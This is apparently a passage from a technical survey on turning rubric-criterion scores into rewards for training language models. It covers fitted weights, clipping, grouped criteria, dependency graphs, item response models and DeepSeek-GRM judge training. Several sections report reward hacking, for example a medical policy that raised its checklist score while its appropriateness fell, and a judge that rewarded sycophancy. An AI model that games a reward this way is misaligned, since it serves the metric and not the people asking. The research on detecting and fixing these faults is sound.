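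The choice of ratings mattered more than the choice of aggregator. When the researchers averaged the ratings of all 14 characters for each response, the additive model's R² rose from 0.575 to 0.695, and it slightly outperformed the neural network. With a separate model for each character, R² ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for a student. A builder with a limited budget would probably gain more from collecting several ratings per response than from using a more sophisticated aggregator, but these raters were all simulated, and real people may disagree in other ways.

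Sprejer and colleagues also ranked the judges by importance. Across 20 repeated fits, truthfulness and instruction following ranked near the top, while harmlessness, honesty and explanatory depth ranked at the bottom. It would be a mistake to drop the harmlessness judge because of its low rank, since the importance measure reflects how confident one can be that a judge has any effect in this dataset. A judge that gives nearly every response the same mark will rank low, however much its rare warnings matter.

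### Fitting 89 weights and then changing them

Gaebler and colleagues fitted a linear reward on a much larger scale, using the 89 active items from the rubric they had derived from Claude's constitution. They fitted it separately for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored the candidate responses on the items. It also ranked them by reading the full constitution and repeatedly picking the remaining response that best accorded with it. Each fit used about 800 rankings.

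For rankings of more than two responses, they used the Plackett–Luce model, which is the same as Bradley–Terry when there are only two. The model ranks responses one at a time, from best to worst. The probability that a response is picked next is e raised to its reward, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all responses not yet ranked. Suppose the ibuprofen responses A and B have rewards of 4.0 and 2.5, and a third has 2.0. The probability that A comes first is 0.74, and the probability that B then beats the third response is 0.62, so the full ranking has a probability of 0.74 × 0.62, or 0.46.

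Because each item has its own weight, an unwanted incentive is visible in the fitted weights. Gemma's weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution it was given discourages sycophancy. Qwen's was near zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. In an ordinary reward model, Gemma's preference for flattery would have been hard to find among billions of parameters. Here the researchers could replace the positive weight with a penalty. They also fitted a version in which weights could not be negative for desirable behaviours or positive for undesirable ones, leaving the two items on political argument unrestricted. This version gave similar results in the training experiments, and it is an easy precaution when labels may be biased.

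Next they changed selected weights and trained models on the results. For each prompt they had a fixed set of candidate responses. They picked the candidate with the highest modified reward, and fine-tuned the model to imitate these winners. To change political lean, they used

R′ = R + (β/2) × σ × (right − left),

where "right" and "left" are the scores for developing right-leaning and left-leaning arguments, σ is the standard deviation of the original reward among the political candidates, and β sets the strength. At β = 1, a response that gains a point on the right-leaning item and loses one on the left-leaning item moves up by one standard deviation.

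Raising β made all three models' answers more conservative, including on seven groups of topics, such as abortion and guns, that were absent from training. The range between the extremes was comparable to the spread among existing models. In a second experiment, the researchers raised the weights on four helpfulness items and left those on the harm items unchanged. The models became more helpful and more harmful. This trade-off was to be expected because, for each prompt, the more helpful of two existing responses was also the less safe, but the researchers could choose the balance by adjusting the weights.

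The penalty on sycophancy also reduced it. The researchers measured how much a model's rating of the same text changed when the user claimed to like or dislike it. Training on poems and mathematical solutions reduced this effect, even for written arguments, which were not included in training. Some of the effect remained under the strongest penalty, partly because noise in the sycophancy score sometimes made the more flattering response look like the less flattering one.

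Changing one weight mostly had little effect on the other behaviours. Adjusting political lean barely changed harmfulness, but raising helpfulness pushed some models in a liberal direction, most clearly Gemma when it had a strong conservative weighting. General knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable across settings, though some trained models did worse than the originals.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to adjust a reward by hand, but the training was mild: the models imitated the best of a few prepared responses and did not search for new ones that would score higher, as a policy does under GRPO. It is not yet known whether the weights would stay this predictable during such a search. Each setting also had only one training run.

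### Weights for criteria that occur only once

Criteria written for a single prompt have no past comparisons to fit weights to, so the weights must come from another source. One option is to ask a language model for all the weights at once. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that this barely improved on equal weights overall and did worse on two of six benchmarks. Its own method asks the model a simpler question, which is which of two criteria is more important for the prompt.

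The model compares every pair of criteria twice, once in each order. If it picks the same criterion both times, that criterion gets a fixed ratio over the other, such as 3 to 1. If its answers disagree, or if it calls the two equal, the ratio is 1. The ratios form a square table, and the method looks for weights whose ratios match the table as closely as possible. It uses the table's principal eigenvector, which is the set of positive weights that all grow by the same factor when multiplied by the table.

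In the ibuprofen rubric, suppose accuracy beats the other three criteria, the warning beats clarity and brevity, and those two tie. With a ratio of 3, the table is

| | Accuracy | Warning | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Warning | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Clarity | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Brevity | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

and the weights come out at about 0.49, 0.28, 0.12 and 0.12. A now earns 0.76 and B earns 0.51, so the accurate response wins without a single preference label.

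The answers may contradict each other. For example, the model might rank accuracy above the warning, the warning above clarity, and clarity above accuracy, which no set of weights can satisfy. The method measures inconsistency by how far the table's largest eigenvalue exceeds the number of criteria. If the excess is too large, the model reviews its earlier answers and reasons and compares every pair again. The method keeps the new table only if it is more consistent.

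Accuracy at picking the better response rose on all six benchmarks, for example from 77.1% to 79.5% on one with expert-written rubrics and from 72.0% to 76.2% on one about following precise instructions. Yang and colleagues also used the scores as rewards for GRPO. On a test that corrects for response length, a 3-billion-parameter policy won 16.7% of comparisons before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights and 23.5% after training with the new weights. A stronger 4-billion-parameter policy won 42.1%, 43.7% and 46.4%, respectively.

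The researchers chose the ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated the accuracy figures somewhat. Still, on the four benchmarks where they varied the ratio, the method beat its best rival on average at every value they tried from 2 upwards. The amount of computation is a more serious drawback. Ten criteria require 90 questions, or 180 with one round of revision, and GPT-4.1 read between 40,000 and 186,000 tokens per prompt. However, the same weights apply to every response to a prompt, so finding them for a GRPO group of 64 takes no more computation than for a single response. The weights also depend on a model's opinion of what matters, and in medicine the model may not know enough to judge this well. For criteria that recur, weights fitted to people's actual choices are more likely to reflect what people want.

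### When a linear model is enough

The best evidence on fitted weights comes from *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They had 21 judges compare about 50,000 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. They then ignored the overall verdicts and, for each dataset, fitted linear weights to predict the reference labels from the attribute judgments. Average agreement with the labels on held-out pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and every judge improved. Part of the gain came from one dataset with obvious differences in style, but the gain without that dataset was still 4 points.

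They also compared the weights with fine-tuning, which changes the judge itself. With 256 labels per dataset, the weights did better for all four judges tested. With all the training data, fine-tuning did better for three of the four. It led by 75.7% to 74.3% for the largest of those three judges and by 72.9% to 69.5% for the smallest. On the three datasets where they varied the amount of data, the weights improved little beyond 128 to 256 labels. So a linear model is a good choice when labels are scarce. With tens of thousands of labels, a builder who uses one may lose a few points of accuracy but gets weights that people can read and change.

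Weights cannot correct bad scores. When two judges in the study disagreed on the winner, they agreed on 86% of attribute comparisons, which suggests that much of their disagreement was about priorities. But agreement was only 64% on factual accuracy and 66% on whether the final answer was correct. If the accuracy scores are unreliable, a better judge or a reference answer will help more than any new aggregator. Weights also don't transfer safely from one set of labels to another, because the preferred responses tended to be wordier in one dataset and less wordy in another.

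The main limitation of a single set of weights is that it can't vary with the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* with ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts 19 scores for each response. They trained a small neural network, the gate, with the Bradley–Terry loss to set the weights of these scores based on the prompt. The gate can give safety a large weight for a dangerous request and a small one for a maths problem. Its weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so it can't penalize length. Most of the 19 scores rose with length, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each, choosing the multiple that brought its correlation with verbosity to zero.

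ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built on. The paper didn't test the same 19 scores with fixed weights, so the benefit of the gate itself is unclear. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combined several judges' score distributions using weights that vary by example. This improved the average rank correlation with the reference scores by 0.079 over pooling the judges equally, but the best method depended on the task and the judges.

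The drawback of gating is that there is no fixed list of weights to check. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, treats ArmoRM as a special case because its effective weights change with every prompt, so any single summary of what it rewards would be misleading. A positive weight on sycophancy is easy to see in a fixed linear model, but in a gated model that weight could be harmless on average and large when users ask for feedback on their poems. An auditor would have to examine the weights on many kinds of prompts.

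A builder who wants something between a single linear model and a neural network can sort prompts into a few types and fit a separate linear model for each, which gives several short lists of weights. The additive model's curves can represent scores with diminishing returns. If several conditions have to hold together, a builder can add a product of probabilities as another feature, like the "ideal" class in Rule Based Rewards. It makes sense to start with the linear model, fit a flexible one to the same scores, and compare how accurately they rank held-out pairs. If the flexible model is better by less than a percentage point, the linear model is the better choice because it is much easier to correct.

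Even with a gate, the reward for any one prompt is still a weighted sum, so several small merits can outweigh a serious fault. If accuracy has a weight of 2.5 and each of six style criteria has a weight of 0.5, a false answer that meets all six style criteria scores 3.0, while a true answer that meets none scores 2.5. To make some faults disqualifying, a builder needs a rule other than a sum.

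## Choosing the rule that combines the criteria

A weighted sum can let small merits outweigh a serious fault, and it can go wrong in three other ways even when the judge makes few mistakes. If scores vary far more on one criterion than on another, equal weights do not give the criteria equal influence. A response can earn credit for meeting one criterion when failing another has made that worthless. Two responses that meet quite different criteria can also get the same total. Papers from 2026 propose a fix for each of these three problems. A more radical option is to drop the formula and have the judge read the whole rubric and give one score.

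### Scores on different scales

When a judge returns log-odds, its scores are much more extreme on some criteria than on others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a criterion's gain, the average score of responses that meet the criterion minus the average score of those that don't. With Mistral-7B judging a dataset that has true labels for every criterion, gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

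To see what unequal gains do, write the score of response X on criterion k as

sₖ(X) = aₖ + gₖmₖ(X) + eₖ(X).

Here mₖ(X) is 1 if X truly meets the criterion and 0 otherwise, aₖ is the average score of responses that don't meet it, gₖ is the gain, and eₖ(X) is whatever remains. The reward is the plain average over K criteria. Subtracting the reward of another response, Y, removes every aₖ. Splitting each gain into the average gain ḡ and its departure from that average then gives

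R(X) − R(Y) = ḡ(n(X) − n(Y))/K + (1/K) Σ (gₖ − ḡ)(mₖ(X) − mₖ(Y)) + (1/K) Σ (eₖ(X) − eₖ(Y)),

where n counts the criteria a response meets. The first term is the base signal, which always favours the response that meets more criteria. The second is the gain imbalance, and the third is the residual.

Suppose three criteria have gains of 20, 4 and 4. Response X meets the second and third, response Y meets only the first, and the residuals are zero. The average gain is 9.33, so the base signal is 9.33/3 = 3.11 in favour of X. The imbalance is (−10.67 − 5.33 − 5.33)/3 = −7.11. The two add up to −4.0, so X loses when it should win. In the Mistral data, the judge's scores ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response, and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

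A criterion's influence is its weight times its gain, so setting weights doesn't remove the problem. A criterion with a weight of 2.5 and a gain of 4 has less influence than one with a weight of 1 and a gain of 20. Fan and colleagues tried a benchmark's official weights on ten combinations of judge and scoring method. Compared with equal weights, the official weights lowered accuracy in four combinations and left it unchanged in two, even though the correct ranking was computed with the official weights. Weights learned from labelled rankings helped in nine of the ten. Fitting weights to the judge's own scores partly corrects for gain, which hand-set weights cannot do.

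Fan and colleagues found that rescaling each criterion so that unmet responses average 0 and met ones average 1 made the ranking worse, even with the true labels, which a builder would not normally have. The share of groups with every pair in the right order fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. This happened because rescaling also divides the residuals by the criterion's gain, which is the gap between its average scores for met and unmet responses. If scores on every criterion are typically off by 2, dividing by a gain of 20 shrinks that error to 0.1, but dividing by a gain of 4 leaves 0.5, so the criteria on which the judge is least decisive add the most noise.

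Their own method, Dual-Center Clipping, limits extreme scores and leaves the rest alone. For each prompt, it:

1. pools the scores of all responses on all criteria and sorts them;
2. tries every split into a low and a high cluster, and adds up the distances of the scores from the median of their cluster;
3. keeps the split with the smallest total, and moves any score outside the two medians to the nearer one;
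4. averages the clipped scores, with weights if the builder has them.

If the gains are again 20, 4 and 4 and every unmet criterion scores −2, the met ones score 18, 2 and 2. Suppose a group of four contains Y, two responses like X, and one that meets only the second criterion. Their pooled scores are one 18, five 2s and six −2s. Splitting the pool between −2 and 2 leaves a total absolute deviation of 16 from the medians of the two parts, while splitting it between 2 and 18 leaves 20. The first split is therefore chosen, and its medians set the limits at −2 and 2. The 18 is cut to 2, and X now beats Y by 0.67 to −0.67. This correction depends on the other responses in the group. If the fourth response were another copy of Y, the split between 2 and 18 would leave the smaller deviation, no score would change, and X would still lose.

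Clipping raised the share of perfectly ordered groups from 75.3% to 77.2% with Mistral on the first dataset, and from 37.0% to 42.1% with a stronger judge on a second dataset labeled by a model. On a separate test set, the stronger judge did slightly better without clipping. Yes/no marks did much worse, at 31.4% for Mistral, mainly because they produce many ties. The effect on training was larger. A policy that scored 43.3 on a writing benchmark reached 45.8 after GRPO with raw scores, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with clipped scores, averaged over three runs. Most of the ranking benefit seems to come from the upper limit, since clipping only high scores ordered 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly and clipping both ends ordered 1,007.

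All of this treats the response that meets more criteria as better. In the ibuprofen example, that response is B, which makes a false claim about food, so clipping alone would not have helped.

### Easy criteria that make up for a critical one

Raising the weight on accuracy was enough to make B lose, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a case where weights were not enough. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a weighted sum over long checklists as the reward. Training raised the model's coverage score from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with detailed rubrics similar to the ones used in training. But it cut the model's appropriateness score from 54.1 to 26.0. That score was based on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is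 clear. When given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by 0.9 points, about as much as scores changed when answers were reworded without changing their meaning. Builders can run this test on any new reward without a training run.

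Their repair, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In triage these are ruling out emergencies, choosing tests, and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns the combined weight of its criteria only if all of them hold:

R = Σ Wⱼhⱼ / Σ Wⱼ,

where Wⱼ is the combined weight of group j and hⱼ is 1 if every criterion in it holds and 0 otherwise. A language model does the sorting once, before training. It also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, and the judge gives one verdict per description. Isolated points now pay less. In a group of three, a policy that meets each of the other two criteria half the time, independently, gains only a quarter as much from meeting the third as a policy that always meets them.

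For the ibuprofen question, accuracy and the main warning could form one group, and clarity and brevity another. With the earlier fitted weights of 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, A scores 0.8 under either rule, while B drops from 0.5 to 0.2 because its correct warning no longer counts. With equal weights, A and B tie at 0.5 under the grouped rule. Grouping stops criteria from making up for one another within a group, but one group can still make up for another because the group scores are added.

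The researchers changed one thing at a time, with three training runs for each version:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

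Halving the maximum response length barely helped either (27.1), so verbosity alone doesn't explain the fall. The grouping makes a real difference, but every trained policy in the table is still far less appropriate than the untrained model. When two other judges compared answers from the ProRubric policy and the untrained model without a rubric, one mostly preferred the ProRubric policy and the other mostly preferred the untrained model.

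Adding one criterion to every checklist was much simpler and did almost as well. The criterion required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. It raised the weighted sum's score from 26.0 to 34.2, and adding it to ProRubric gave 43.1. The criterion nearly matches what the appropriateness test measures, so the comparison overstates its benefit. Still, a builder who knows what a rubric leaves out should probably add the missing criterion before changing the rule.

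The effect also varies by subject. On a more general measure of appropriateness, the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing.

Yu and colleagues use a stricter rule for questions about images. They mark each criterion as essential or additional, and set the reward to zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Additional criteria therefore affect the reward only if the response passes this test. They also stretch each criterion's scores within a GRPO group, because text with one error and text with ten could both score above 0.9. If all the scores are above a threshold, the lowest becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1.

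According to their formulas, the two steps together can give a high-scoring response zero reward. Suppose a response scores 0.96 on two essential criteria, and other responses in the group range from 0.92 to 1. Stretching turns both scores into 0.75, which counts as partly met, so the reward is zero. A builder who wants a gate can avoid this by applying it to the original scores. The paper's main results don't test the gate separately, so its contribution to the policy's gains is unknown.

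### Credit that depends on another criterion

Some criteria matter only if another one holds. A response shouldn't earn much for using evidence if the evidence is false, and a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the response gives medical advice. A weighted sum counts these scores whether or not the other criterion holds. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* points out that this can produce undeserved credit or penalties even when the judge is right about every criterion, though a mistaken verdict can affect the total in the same way.

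GEAR, the method in that paper, uses a graph of such links. A language model draws the graph once for each prompt's rubric, with an arrow from each condition (the parent) to the criterion that depends on it (the child). During training, the judge gives each criterion a score p between 0 and 1, which GEAR treats as the probability that the criterion holds. A criterion with no parents keeps its score, so q = p. For the others, GEAR multiplies p by one factor per parent:

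q(child) = p(child) × Π [q(parent) + (1 − q(parent)) × λ].

The number λ is the share of the child's credit that remains if the parent fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the child applies only if the parent holds. The reward is the usual weighted sum, with q in place of p.

Suppose the ibuprofen rubric also asks for practical advice on lowering the risk, with accuracy as a strong prerequisite. Response B tells the user to take the tablets with food, and the judge gives the response 0.9 for practical advice and 0.1 for accuracy. The adjusted score for practical advice is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25. With an accuracy score of 0.9, the adjusted score would have been 0.83.

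A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO averaged 66.4 across medical, writing and legal benchmarks when the reward was a weighted sum and 72.6 when it came from GEAR. On the medical benchmark, the policy scored 62.9 with GEAR's real graph and 55.8 with the graph's arrows randomly rearranged, slightly below the weighted sum's 56.7, so the placement of the arrows mattered. In blind comparisons of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred GEAR's in 73% of those that weren't ties. Two annotators accepted 92% of the 180 arrows they checked, but this check could not find missing arrows.

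Writing each condition into the text of the dependent criterion, while keeping the weighted sum, achieved more than half of GEAR's improvement without a graph. It raised the average over two policies from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR, so it is the obvious thing to try first.

GEAR also removes some credit that a response deserves. In 300 human-labelled cases, it kept 65% of the credit whose conditions held. Hard gating, which drops a criterion's credit entirely when its parent fails, kept only 23% and trained a worse policy than the weighted sum did (64.0 on average).

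This seems to conflict with ProRubric, which also withholds all credit when one criterion fails. A likely explanation is that the two rules depend on different numbers of separate verdicts. If a judge is right about each of five criteria 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. Hard gating accumulates errors this way, whereas ProRubric's judge reads a group as a whole and makes one decision. The two papers also measured different things. GEAR's benchmarks use the same general kind of rubrics as its training, so its results don't show whether it would have prevented the fall in appropriateness.

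### Different answers with the same total

With yes/no marks and equal weights, a response that meets the two easiest criteria of three earns the same as one that meets the two hardest. GRPO then treats them as equally good. Rubric Response Theory, the method in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrows a model from educational testing to tell them apart. Each response has a hidden quality z, and each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. The probability that a response meets the criterion is

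P(met) = Φ(a(z − b)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At z = b the probability is one half. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts, given a prior belief that quality follows a normal distribution centred on 0.

A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, so the method works for unseen rubrics. At each training step, the algorithm estimates the quality of the new responses, then adjusts the network to make the verdicts on those responses more probable. This keeps the difficulties up to date as the policy improves.

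Suppose three criteria have difficulties −1, 0 and 1, each has discrimination 1, and the prior has variance 1. A response that meets the two easier criteria scores 0.34, and one that meets the two harder criteria scores 0.25. The second response scores lower because failing an easy criterion is strong evidence of low quality. Difficulty affects the ranking only because the model uses a normal curve. With the more common logistic curve, the ranking would again depend only on a weighted sum, in which each criterion met adds its discrimination.

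The normal curve, however, makes the score sensitive to errors on hard criteria. Suppose one criterion has difficulty 4 and the other two have difficulty 0. A response that meets only the hard criterion scores 0.78, slightly more than the 0.76 for one that meets both easy criteria. A response that meets none scores −0.77, but a single mistaken "yes" on the hard criterion would raise its score to 0.78, so criteria this hard need a reliable judge.

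A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with this reward met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained with ordinary GRPO, averaged over four datasets. In medicine and science, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points on the criteria that were hard for the untrained model. For two other policies, the differences were close to zero (−0.2 and +0.1 points), and each condition had only one training run, so the evidence that this reward produces better policies is weak. All three policies gave shorter responses, which is encouraging given the weighted sum's effect in medicine.

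For a reward based on principles, the bigger concern is that the method drops the builder's weights. It counts a criterion more when the verdict on it is more informative about overall quality, regardless of the criterion's importance. The network could learn a low discrimination for a rule against dangerous advice if that rule has little to do with the other criteria. The model also assumes that all the criteria reflect one quality and are otherwise independent, but accuracy and brevity often conflict, as they did in responses A and B. The researchers found that the estimated quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between criteria, and that much of the rest came from criteria with similar wording. Removing duplicates would help, but conflicting criteria would still not reflect a single quality.

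### One score for the whole rubric

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared combining the criteria with a fixed formula and letting the judge combine them. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the response and the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and returns a single score from 1 to 10. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts.

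Implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with a judge that gave a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% in HealthBench score and up to 7% in accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Part of the benefit came from the reference answers used to write the rubrics. In a smaller medical experiment, the policy scored 23.9% with no rubric, 32.0% with rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer, and 35.9% with rubrics that the same model wrote with one. A policy trained with a judge that saw the reference answer but no rubric scored 31.7%.

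The medical experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are a better test of the rule because the criteria stayed the same. For the 4-billion-parameter policy, implicit aggregation matched ProRubric. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, appropriateness was 29.5 with the weighted sum, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with implicit aggregation. So a judge that reads the list can do as well as a carefully built set of groups.

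It did less well in science, recovering 0.5 to 3.2 points of appropriateness in three runs, while ProRubric recovered 7.5 on average. The science criteria asked for substantive steps, such as a particular derivation, and the researchers suggest that a long list of such criteria overburdens the judge.

The range of scores also matters. When the researchers merged the whole rubric into one description with a yes/no verdict, all the responses in about two thirds of the GRPO groups got the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from those groups. A scale from 1 to 10 allows more variation in the rewards.

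Implicit aggregation needs only one request per response, but the builder gives up control because there are no fitted weights to inspect or change. The importance labels may have little effect. In one comparison, Gunjal and colleagues removed them and the policy's score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. They regard fixed weights as brittle and hard to tune but easier to interpret, and leave the choice to the builder.

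### Matching the rule to the fault

Each fault has a sign that a builder can look for before training:

| Sign | Rule to try | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for met and unmet criteria are much further apart on some criteria than on others | Clip extreme scores within each group | An extreme score shows the judge's confidence, not the criterion's importance |
| Deleting the key advice hardly lowers the reward | Group criteria that must all hold | Every criterion in a group is necessary, and the judge can assess the group as a whole |
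| Responses earn credit for points whose prerequisites failed | Write the condition into the criterion, or use a graph | The links are correct, and a failed condition can only reduce credit |
| Many responses to a prompt tie, although they meet different criteria | Estimate quality with an item response model | One quality lies behind all the criteria, and their importance can be ignored |
| Several of these occur, and the builder doesn't need adjustable weights | Ask for one score on the whole rubric | The judge balances the criteria as the builder would |

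No experiment has compared all five rules on the same policy and benchmarks, so differences in the gains that papers report are weak evidence about which rule is best. Clipping has no effect on yes/no marks, because the two medians are 0 and 1, so there is no point in combining it with the item response model, which requires yes/no marks.

A weighted sum is the most sensible start for a builder who wants to keep control of the principles. The builder should write any conditions into the criteria and group the critical criteria before fitting the weights, because weights fitted to the old scores will no longer be right after those changes.

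## Training a judge that writes its own principles, and voting over its critiques

All the rules so far combine scores on criteria set before the judge reads a response. A judge can also write its own criteria to suit each prompt and its responses. Liu and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published such a judge, DeepSeek-GRM, in April 2025.

The judge reads the prompt and all the responses together. Its instructions list four general criteria (following instructions, usefulness, level of detail and relevance) and describe what earns each range of scores. The judge adds criteria specific to the prompt, gives each a percentage weight, analyses the responses, and scores each response with a whole number from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues call the added criteria principles, though most are as specific as the items in a rubric.

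For the ibuprofen question, the judge might write "accuracy (40%), warning about blood pressure (30%), clarity (20%), brevity (10%)", and then score response A 8 and response B 5. A program reads only the two final scores and doesn't calculate them from the weights, so the judge could give accuracy 40% and still score the inaccurate response higher. This is implicit aggregation, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, except that the judge writes most of the rubric.

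### Do self-written principles help?

Before training the judge, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles improve verdicts at all. GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the responses four times for each test item, and the researchers kept the principles that had led it to the right winner. Two models then judged with no principles, with principles they wrote themselves, and with the filtered ones. The figures are the percentage of right verdicts on difficult chat comparisons (Chat Hard) and on prompts with precise instructions (IFEval):

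| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Self-written principles made GPT-4o slightly worse and helped Gemma only on Chat Hard. The filtered principles helped both models on both tests. But the filter needs the right answer to the item being judged, so nobody could use it on a new prompt. It also leaks part of that answer, because principles that stress the better response's strengths are more likely to pass. GPT-4o, a stronger model than Gemma, wrote the filtered principles, which could also explain Gemma's rise from 64.0 to 68.0.

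The training was meant to produce good principles without the filter, and a later test suggests that it did. When GPT-4o used principles written by the trained DeepSeek-GRM, which were chosen without labels, it scored 78.1 on Chat Hard and 58.3 on IFEval, slightly more than with the filtered ones. However, DeepSeek-GRM reads the responses before it writes its principles. If it already tends to rate shorter responses higher, it may write "avoids unnecessary detail", and any judge that uses this principle will tend to do the same.

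### Self-Principled Critique Tuning

Liu and colleagues' training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, starts with rejection sampling. An existing model, DeepSeek-V2.5, writes three critiques for each example in a preference dataset, each with its own principles and scores. The researchers discard every critique that picks the wrong winner. If all three are right, they discard the example as too easy.

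On some examples the model almost never picks the best response. The researchers therefore also try hinted sampling, in which they tell the model which response is best, ask for one critique, and keep the critique if its scores agree with the hint. Hinted critiques sometimes take shortcuts, especially on reasoning problems, because the model can reach the verdict without working through the problem. The researchers then train the judge, starting from Gemma-2-27B, to imitate about 186,000 of the surviving critiques, mixed with 1.07 million ordinary instruction-following examples.

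The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, and here the judge is the model in training. It writes four critiques for each example, and each critique earns

reward = +1 if the best response gets the highest score, and −1 otherwise.

If response A is labeled better than response B, the judge gets a reward of +1 for scoring them 8 and 7, or 9 and 2, and −1 for a 7–7 tie. If three of the four critiques score A higher, those three each get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. If all four score A higher, their advantages are zero and the judge learns nothing from the example. The researchers removed the easiest examples from this stage as well. For single responses to questions with a checkable answer, the judge gives a score of 1 or 0 and gets a reward of +1 if it is right.

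This reward doesn't account for how far apart the scores are or how the responses below the best one are ordered. A policy trained with GRPO learns from both, so the reward doesn't train the judge for part of its later use. The reward also applies to the critique as a whole, so a critique with good principles gets −1 if the judge misapplies them and picks the wrong response, while one with a false reason gets +1 if the judge picks the right response.

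Reinforcement learning needed a strong KL penalty to keep the judge close to its starting point. With a weak penalty, the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of test item, such as ordinary chat or harmlessness. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths, and the strongest was the most stable. The two training stages together took about 35 hours on 128 A100 GPUs.

They then removed parts of the method one at a time. The scores are averages over four sets of benchmark results:

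| Version of the judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both stages | 69.9 |
| Both stages, no principles | 67.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the sampled critiques | 68.7 |
| First stage only | 68.8 |
| First stage only, no hinted critiques | 68.0 |
| First stage only, no unhinted critiques | 67.4 |
| First stage only, no sampled critiques of either kind | 66.1 |
| First stage only, no general instruction data | 63.3 |

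Writing principles raises the judge's score by 2.4 points. Reinforcement learning adds only 1.1 points after the first stage but 2.6 when the judge has seen no sampled critiques, so the judge seems to learn much the same thing in both stages. The general instruction data matters more than either. Varied judging data also helps. Without the comparisons of mathematical solutions, the judge's accuracy on Chat Hard fell from 78.3% to 70.4%. The researchers give no error bars, so differences of about a point may not mean much.

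Reinforcement learning made a much bigger difference in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studied judges of creative writing. An untrained judge agreed with the reference labels 60.0% of the time. Fine-tuning it on its own successful critiques raised this to 60.7%, training it to imitate a larger model's reasoning raised it to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning with GRPO raised it to 83.2%. But the reference labels came from another trained judge, and learning to match one model's labels is probably easier than predicting the choices of many people.

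### Voting over critiques

To pool the scores from several critiques, Liu and colleagues add them up:

total score of a response = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ,

where s₁ to sₖ are its scores in k critiques. They shuffle the responses before each run, so that a habit of favouring the first one cancels out. Adding also produces finer distinctions. One critique can give a response only ten different scores, but the total over 32 critiques can be any whole number from 32 to 320, and ties become rare.

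The gain from voting depends on the baseline. To produce different critiques, the judge has to choose its words partly at random, which makes each critique a little worse on average. A single random critique scored 67.9, while greedy decoding, in which the judge always writes the most probable next word, scored 69.9. With scores totaled over 8 random critiques, the judge scored 70.6, and over 32 it scored 71.0. The paper reports a gain of 3.1 points for 32 critiques, which is correct relative to one random critique. A builder who currently runs the judge once with greedy decoding would gain 1.1 points for 32 times as many critiques, with 0.7 points of that coming from the first 8.

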